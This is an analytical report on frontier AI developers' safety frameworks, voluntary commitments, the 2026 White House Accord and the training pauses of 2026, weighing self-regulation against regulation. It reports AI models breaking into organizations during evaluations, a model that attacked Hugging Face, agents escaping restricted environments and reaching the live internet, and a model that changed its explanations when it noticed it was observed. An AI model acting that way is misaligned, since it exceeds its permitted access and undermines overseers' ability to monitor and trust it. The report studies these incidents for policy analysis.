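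The condition that companies face a threat of law is partly met in AI. Two states have AI safety laws, but the federal government still leaves most of AI safety to the companies and has no inspectors inside AI laboratories comparable to the NRC's at reactors. If Short and Toffel's findings carry over to AI, the lack of routine inspection may matter more than the lack of an explicit threat.

A developer's own interests will also align with safety more closely for some types of harm than for others, as they did in the chemical industry. A developer loses money if thieves steal its model or if the model deletes a large customer's files, so it has good reason to learn from its peers how to prevent both. It has much less reason to spend money preventing untraceable fraud against strangers.

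## What AI developers have promised and how the promises have changed

Each frontier AI developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The developers have no common written standards like those that inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) apply to every American nuclear plant.

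### How a safety framework works

A developer starts by naming a danger, usually one that could kill a great many people. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July names chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on, and AI that speeds up research enough to upset the balance of power between countries.

The developer then sets a capability threshold for each danger. A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic background. But the threshold does not specify how much help is significant, so careful people could disagree about whether a model has reached it.

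In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were small, and someone with a good written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

The companies themselves decide what such a result means. Anthropic's executives could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. At OpenAI, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides. Outsiders now have a small role at Anthropic. The company says that since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers.

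Anthropic's safeguards for the lower weapons threshold include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. The company also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights from theft. If a developer cannot make a model safe enough, a strict framework requires it to withhold the model or stop developing it.

The developer can also change any of these steps. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it can still change any practices that go beyond those rules.

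### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral from France and Zhipu AI from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

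The companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below them. They would assign responsibility for this work to particular people and report publicly on its progress, except where publication would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could find no safeguards that kept the risk below its threshold.

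This last promise is weakened by the fact that each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from trusted outsiders, including their home governments, but only "as appropriate", and nobody can penalize a company that breaks the commitments. Still, the commitments made no exception for a company whose rivals were less careful. Within a year, two of the largest signatories had added such an exception to their own frameworks.

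### Exceptions for what rivals do

When Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025, it wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. For example, if one developer spends heavily to stop thieves from copying a model that could help someone build a weapon, but a rival leaves an equally capable model unprotected, the thieves will take the rival's model and the first developer's spending will have prevented very little.

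OpenAI added a similar exception two months later. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. But the company also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI would do this only if overall risk did not increase. OpenAI also promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

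These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more careful than the rival.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model of more than "medium" risk. It would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The exception for critical-risk models loosened the policy, but the change for high-risk models is smaller than it looks. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the new categories describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Under either version, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous capabilities once it judged the safeguards good enough.

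OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk that could hold up a release. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three kinds of capability, including biological and chemical ones. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that the company could deal with political manipulation by restricting how customers use its models and watching for violations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing. He pointed out that the earlier framework had described a critical level at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Restrictions on customers would be a poor defense against such a model. Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which is much the same danger.

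Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complained that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. He said OpenAI had left this off its list of changes.

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. The company promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, if it could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" excludes models that only match what people can already get elsewhere, because Meta reasoned that such models add little danger. But two developers could each cite the other's model as a reason not to stop. In April 2026, when Meta released its Muse Spark model, it updated the framework and added the danger of losing control of a model.

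### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. This was a unilateral commitment, meaning one that a company undertakes to keep whatever its competitors do, but it was never quite as firm as many people assumed. Under the October 2024 version of the commitment, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

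Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic explains that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two can differ a great deal. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security about equal to RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand most operations by the world's most capable state hackers.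 For its own models of this kind, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, applied to more kinds of use.

Anthropic also made some commitments that lapse or weaken if competitors do not act likewise. It will follow the industry recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports on its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals are not hard commitments, though the company says missing one would "reflect poorly" on it. The risk reports may prove more valuable, because they are supposed to explain why Anthropic thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, which a pass or fail against a threshold would not show.

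Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that, without a clear point at which development must stop, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's explanation is open to another objection. The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise until then. On the other hand, a company that expects to break a promise is more honest if it gives notice than if it waits until the promise becomes hard to keep.

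In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its policy clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that year it delayed training for six weeks, although the policy no longer required it to.

### Learning from experience or lowering the bar

Nobody knew in 2023 how best to test these models, so a company that never changed its framework would be stuck with its early mistakes. After the first year, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a tight schedule led to rushed and less accurate work. It had also wanted its tests to show that a model would stay below a threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. Its methods could not predict that with confidence, so in one area it relied on rough estimates, and it stated this in the revised policy.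 Both changes look like lessons from experience, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

Even a clarification can change what readers should expect from a promise. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, and readers of version 3 pointed out that this could mean doubling either the gain in models' abilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant the gain in abilities. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less than that, so a model is likely to reach the threshold later under the meaning Anthropic chose. Anthropic said that the edit did not significantly change the policy's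 substance. That may be true of what it had always intended, but a reader who had understood the threshold the other way should now expect the stronger safeguards later.

One way to tell whether new rules reflect learning or a lower standard is to apply the old and new rules to the same model and test results. If only the new rules would allow the model's release, the company has lowered its standard unless it can show that the requirement it dropped did little good. To defend its longer testing interval, Anthropic could publish the results of rushed and unhurried tests of one model. To defend its change on persuasion, OpenAI could publish evidence that its restrictions on customers stop large-scale manipulation.

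A rule change is also less suspect when it comes long before any model nears the threshold, because the company does not yet know whom the change will help. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that the company no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against a determined employee may well have been unrealistic, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that the company adjusted the standard to what it could manage.

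OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2026. Its 2025 framework called for development to halt at the critical level of cybersecurity capability until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached that level. The company said the same day that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had good reason to, because the attack on Hugging Face had begun in an internal test, and the 2025 framework had paid more attention to release than to risks before it. But a company that rewrites its rules while a valuable model is waiting is under pressure to write rules the model can pass.

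All four companies have at times made their rules stricter, as a company that was only correcting mistakes would sometimes have to do. Anthropic has added thresholds and given its trust a say in outside reviews, while Google DeepMind and Meta have added new dangers. But adding a danger costs a developer little until a model comes close to posing it, whereas dropping a promise to pause saves money as soon as a pause would have been required.

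Anthropic's change of February 2026 is easier to classify than most because the company lowered what it promised to do alone in response to what it expected its competitors to do. It did not claim to have learned that its old safeguards were unnecessary, and it still recommends strong ones for the whole industry. Other changes would be easier to classify if companies stated in advance which findings would lead them to loosen or tighten a rule, since outsiders could then compare the next revision with those statements.

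### The White House Accord

The agreement that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has the full title "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, and it calls for four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
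- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

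The Accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments on who checks a company and weaker on what the company must do about a danger.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for severe risk | Each company sets its own | None |
| Duty to stop | If safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |
| Outside checks | The company explains what part outsiders play | An external auditor or evaluator |
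| Oversight inside the company | The company assigns responsibility | An internal team and a board committee |
| Publication | A safety framework, with exceptions for sensitive details | None required |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None |

No federal agency supervises the Accord, according to National Law Review. The text does not define who qualifies as an independent auditor or specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. If an auditor reported that a model was dangerous, the company could therefore still release it without breaking any specific term. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the government's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

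The Accord also covers fewer companies than signed in Seoul. Microsoft signed in Seoul, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing. None of the Chinese or European companies that signed in Seoul has signed the Accord.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when officials met the six companies (SpaceX represented xAI, which it owns). CNA (2026) reported the deadlines from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore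 start work a month before the companies have to set minimum standards for the controls being audited.

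## Whether AI developers have kept their promises

The first deadlines under the White House Accord fall at the end of December 2026, so it is too early to know whether its signers will meet them. Researchers have had more time to check whether AI companies kept the commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

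*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published. They agreed in 76 percent of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

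The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not show that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defenses against theft in detail. Some signers develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to satisfy two of the three indicators on model weights, so other developers could probably have done the same.

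Some of the scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they had no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also hard to tell how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had to do anyway to sell them. The seven that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Their evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and most of the rewritten frameworks.

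### Grades for frameworks and for practices

Safety frameworks contain more detailed promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The standard was demanding, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54 percent. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

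These scores measure how much companies promised in their frameworks, not whether they kept those promises. But weak promises are harder to break. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep its promise without pausing. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, so outsiders often have no fixed standard for judging a later decision.

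The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they have written. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades.

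Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got better than a D+ in that category.

The grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) depend heavily on judgment. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Small changes between editions therefore mean little. OpenAI had a C+, and its numerical score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The drop in xAI's score, from 1.17 to 0.65, is harder to dismiss, although xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey.

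Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call, organized by the institute itself, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A careful company could reasonably disagree with that call. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

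Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers that publish their models' weights, because their customers build in the safety controls. That may explain some of Mistral's low grades, but not its lack of a safety framework, since Meta published one while it was still giving away its models' weights.

The index is only indirect evidence of whether companies kept their promises, because a company could keep them all and still get a poor grade. Two of its findings are more direct. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The public loses the protection it expected, even though changing a pledge is not the same as breaking it. OpenAI also disclosed that outsiders had finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use". In Seoul it had promised to assess a model's risks before deploying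 it. Whether it kept that promise depends on whether internal use counts as deployment and whether its own tests were enough.

### Missing frameworks and late model cards

The Seoul commitments required each signer to publish a safety framework by February 2025, a promise that is easy to check. The number of signers eventually grew from sixteen to twenty. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signers, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence.

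Most other alleged breaches are harder to judge, because the promise was vague or the company says the promise did not apply. Several concern model cards, also called system cards, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Stelling and colleagues count this as a failure to follow through, since xAI's framework said the company would share its test results. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said at the time that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August.

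xAI's framework was still a draft when Grok 4 came out, five months after the Seoul deadline for a finished one. Because xAI had missed that deadline, it would be a poor defense to argue that the draft did not yet bind the company. The draft set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published the month after the release.

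Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It said it had tested the model and that a card was not yet due because the release was experimental. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them. Calling a release experimental may lead users to expect mistakes, but it does not reduce the risk to the public from a dangerous ability. Still, if Google did test the model, as it said, publishing the card three weeks late was a much smaller failure than skipping the tests would have been.

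OpenAI had a better excuse a few weeks later, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not at the frontier. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, but OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 did not qualify.

A newer dispute concerns embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give them access close to an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. thezvi credits both companies with letting evaluators in, but thinks neither has given them the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. If he is right, the companies have kept only part of a promise they made knowing they had those secrets.

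### Pauses and withheld models

Publishing a model card takes a developer little work, so late cards do not show what the company would do if keeping a promise hurt its business. Five decisions from 2026 are better evidence, because each delayed a model or limited its use.

| Decision | How long it lasted | What came before it | Kind of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model | February to June | Evidence of the model's hacking ability | Proactive |
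| OpenAI paused training of its Astra model | More than two weeks, by mid-August | The attack on Hugging Face | Reactive |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | A model that got onto the internet | Reactive |
| OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date announced | Its researchers' concerns about the model | Partly proactive |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model | At least six weeks, from November | No incident, by its own account | Proactive |

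Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic therefore gave a preview version only to selected organizations, so they could find and repair flaws in their software. It did so voluntarily, before criminals could use the model. Amodei wrote in an October post, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

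That is his own estimate, but rivals were close enough for a four-month wait to matter. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it on national security grounds, although Anthropic had judged it ready. Withholding a model from customers also does not prevent accidents during testing. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during evaluations.

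OpenAI's first pause followed an attack that had already harmed another company. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to 杨, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Sam Altman said that no single event had led to the pause, and pointed instead to a series of research findings that models were improving faster than expected and sometimes behaving in ways the company did not intend.

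Those findings may well have mattered, but OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what its models were trying to do. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that OpenAI had underestimated the system and so had not used them in the test that led to the attack. The company began extending its monitoring to training and evaluation only afterward.

The pause is also some evidence that OpenAI kept a promise. Its framework called for a halt at the critical level of hacking ability, which Astra may have reached, and OpenAI stopped much of the work on Astra. It also kept its largest training run on hold while it prepared new safety rules. Its announcement that Astra might have crossed the threshold suggests that it did not intend to ignore the framework.

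In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it had contained the incident, and this time it paused frontier model training, for 11 days, before any known damage. But it was responding to another containment failure, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

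OpenAI's eleven-day pause was relatively short, and it exposed weaknesses that could have led to another attack. OpenAI repaired what it had found and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

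The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. The decision was proactive in that OpenAI acted before customers could use the model. But after a summer of attacks by its agents, another would have been very damaging, and the company might have released the same model a year earlier. OpenAI also gave up whatever it would have earned from a finished product, a more immediate loss than a delay in training.

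### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November until at least January. He said that the company wanted to meet a higher standard before it began, and that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in the meantime the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security projects, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following.

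Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, because leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, however. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

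Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company alone also decides when its safeguards are good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. The filing does not show how long Anthropic would have waited anyway for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

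Anthropic also kept selling its existing products and released new versions of two models on 9 November. The delay will therefore reduce its revenue only if it makes a later model less competitive. Its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though funds that track a stock index had to buy them that day anyway. Investors may have thought the delay would cost the company little, or that better security justified it.

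The delay counts as proactive if Amodei's account is accurate. Anthropic was under some outside pressure, because the public already knew about attacks by several developers' models, including its own. But no regulator had ordered the delay, and Anthropic's policy no longer required a pause.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the whole industry seemed to be slowing down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote on 19 August that frontier development looked "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement. A month later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, and claimed that this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The suit shows that companies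 risk being sued if they slow down together, though the accusation is not evidence that these companies had an agreement.

Model releases continued. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second pause began. Most of the work on Opus 5.5 must have come earlier, so the launch does not prove that Anthropic was training new models at full speed that week. Outsiders can count releases, but they usually learn about training runs only when a company chooses to announce them. But if Anthropic did lose much of its lead while it held back Mythos, its rivals must have continued to improve their models during those months.

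In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute found that these statements came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms each could verify, and no company offered to go first. OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice on its own by the end of September, each time after a containment failure, and in November Anthropic delayed one stage of training for one model.

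Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails a few hours after Amodei's announcement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. These limits would restrict future systems, whereas Anthropic had postponed work it had planned to start that month.

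## The case for leaving decisions to developers

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to pause in 2026, and the Trump administration thinks such decisions should stay with the companies. On the day six companies signed the White House Accord, the president said he saw "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the signers were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported.

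The best case for this policy combines arguments from several people, not all of whom would accept the conclusion:

1. **Developers know their own systems better than anyone else does.** Braithwaite made a similar point about corporations in general.
2. **Developers can change their rules faster than legislatures can.** Washington Examiner's *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* predicts that Congress will not write technical requirements fast enough to keep pace with frontier AI.
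3. **Developers have their own reasons to avoid a disaster.** Sacks argues that product liability and market pressure already discipline them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.
4. **Regulation would do worse.** Sacks expects large developers to capture the regulator, politicians to use it for censorship, and China to overtake the United States. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) shares his worry that compliance costs would favor large firms.

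The case for leaving decisions to developers depends on how self-regulation compares with regulation, because a company could be knowledgeable, quick and careful and still make worse decisions than it would with a regulator watching.

Even Sacks would accept some outside checks on developers. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg interview, reports that he would accept narrow standards for transparency and audits if the auditors had no ties to AI companies. He also agrees with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that companies should face lawsuits if they release unsafe models. He would leave decisions before a release to developers and have courts deal with any harm afterward.

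### What developers know and how fast they act

A developer has the training records, the test results and the staff who built the model, while outsiders mostly see the finished product. But this knowledge is not always enough. OpenAI had all these advantages in July 2026 and still underestimated the system that attacked Hugging Face, according to its chief scientist.

Better models may also be harder to understand. OpenAI reported that in one test of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with an earlier model to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra. But Tom's Hardware reports that Astra began to recognize when researchers were watching it and altered its explanations to suit the study. A developer's inside knowledge of its model is less useful if the model behaves differently when observed.

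Sacks himself leaves safety to developers but trusts their judgment only up to a point. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that Anthropic has hyped its concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He could be right on both counts, since a company can be good at making its product work and still exaggerate distant dangers. The Blaze points out that Amodei was OpenAI's research director when it held back GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. But if developers can wrongly judge a model too dangerous, they can also overlook real dangers.

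Government can acquire some of this knowledge. FAI, a technology think tank, notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, already develops tests for advanced models. The center could supply methods that everyone respects while other officials make the decisions. An early draft of one bill would have given it $100 million a year. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. At that salary, the budget would pay for at most 250 people, with nothing left for computing power. That could be enough to test the models of about a dozen companies, but probably not to match what those companies know about how they built their models.

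Developers can clearly fix a bad rule faster than legislatures can. Anthropic, for example, has revised its safety policy more often than legislatures usually amend a law. But a company can also loosen a good rule quickly, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Amodei agrees that government is slow. In June 2026 he compared it to Treebeard, a creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He concluded that lawmakers should start early. The Washington Examiner piece also gives Congress a role, suggesting that it set lasting principles and direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop the tests. Government's slowness is therefore a good reason to keep the technical details out of a statute, but not a reason to let developers decide whether a model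 is safe enough to release.

### Whether self-interest is enough

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned". Companies lose customers when their products fail, but this gives them much less reason to prevent harms that are rare, enormous or hard to trace. AI executives also have reason to be careful because a large enough catastrophe would kill them too. But they would gain far more than most people if everything went well, so they might accept a risk that others would refuse.

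Amodei describes another incentive, the "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Amodei writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

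The mechanism is plausible, though the only evidence for its strength is Amodei's own account. It should work best for practices that job candidates can see, such as publishing a safety framework, and less well for those they are unlikely to know about, such as whether a company isolates its internal tests properly. Amodei admits that the mechanism works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also wants Congress to pass a law, so he does not think these incentives are sufficient.

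### Capture and the cost to small companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a body to test frontier models before release. Independent technical experts would run it, leading developers would fund it, and each review would take up to 30 days, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States, according to the text Marcus quotes in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

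Sacks attacked the plan in August. He said the word "self" in "self-regulation" was a "total fig leaf", because the body would report to the government and approve models. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers wait in line for licenses. He compared it to the federal agencies that he said take years to approve drugs and aircraft, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

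He is right about the name, at least once the tests become compulsory. The comparison with drug approval is weaker, since 30 days is far shorter than several years and only a few companies build frontier models. But a time limit does not guarantee enough testers, and if the body had too few, models would either wait in the line Sacks describes or be released after a superficial check.

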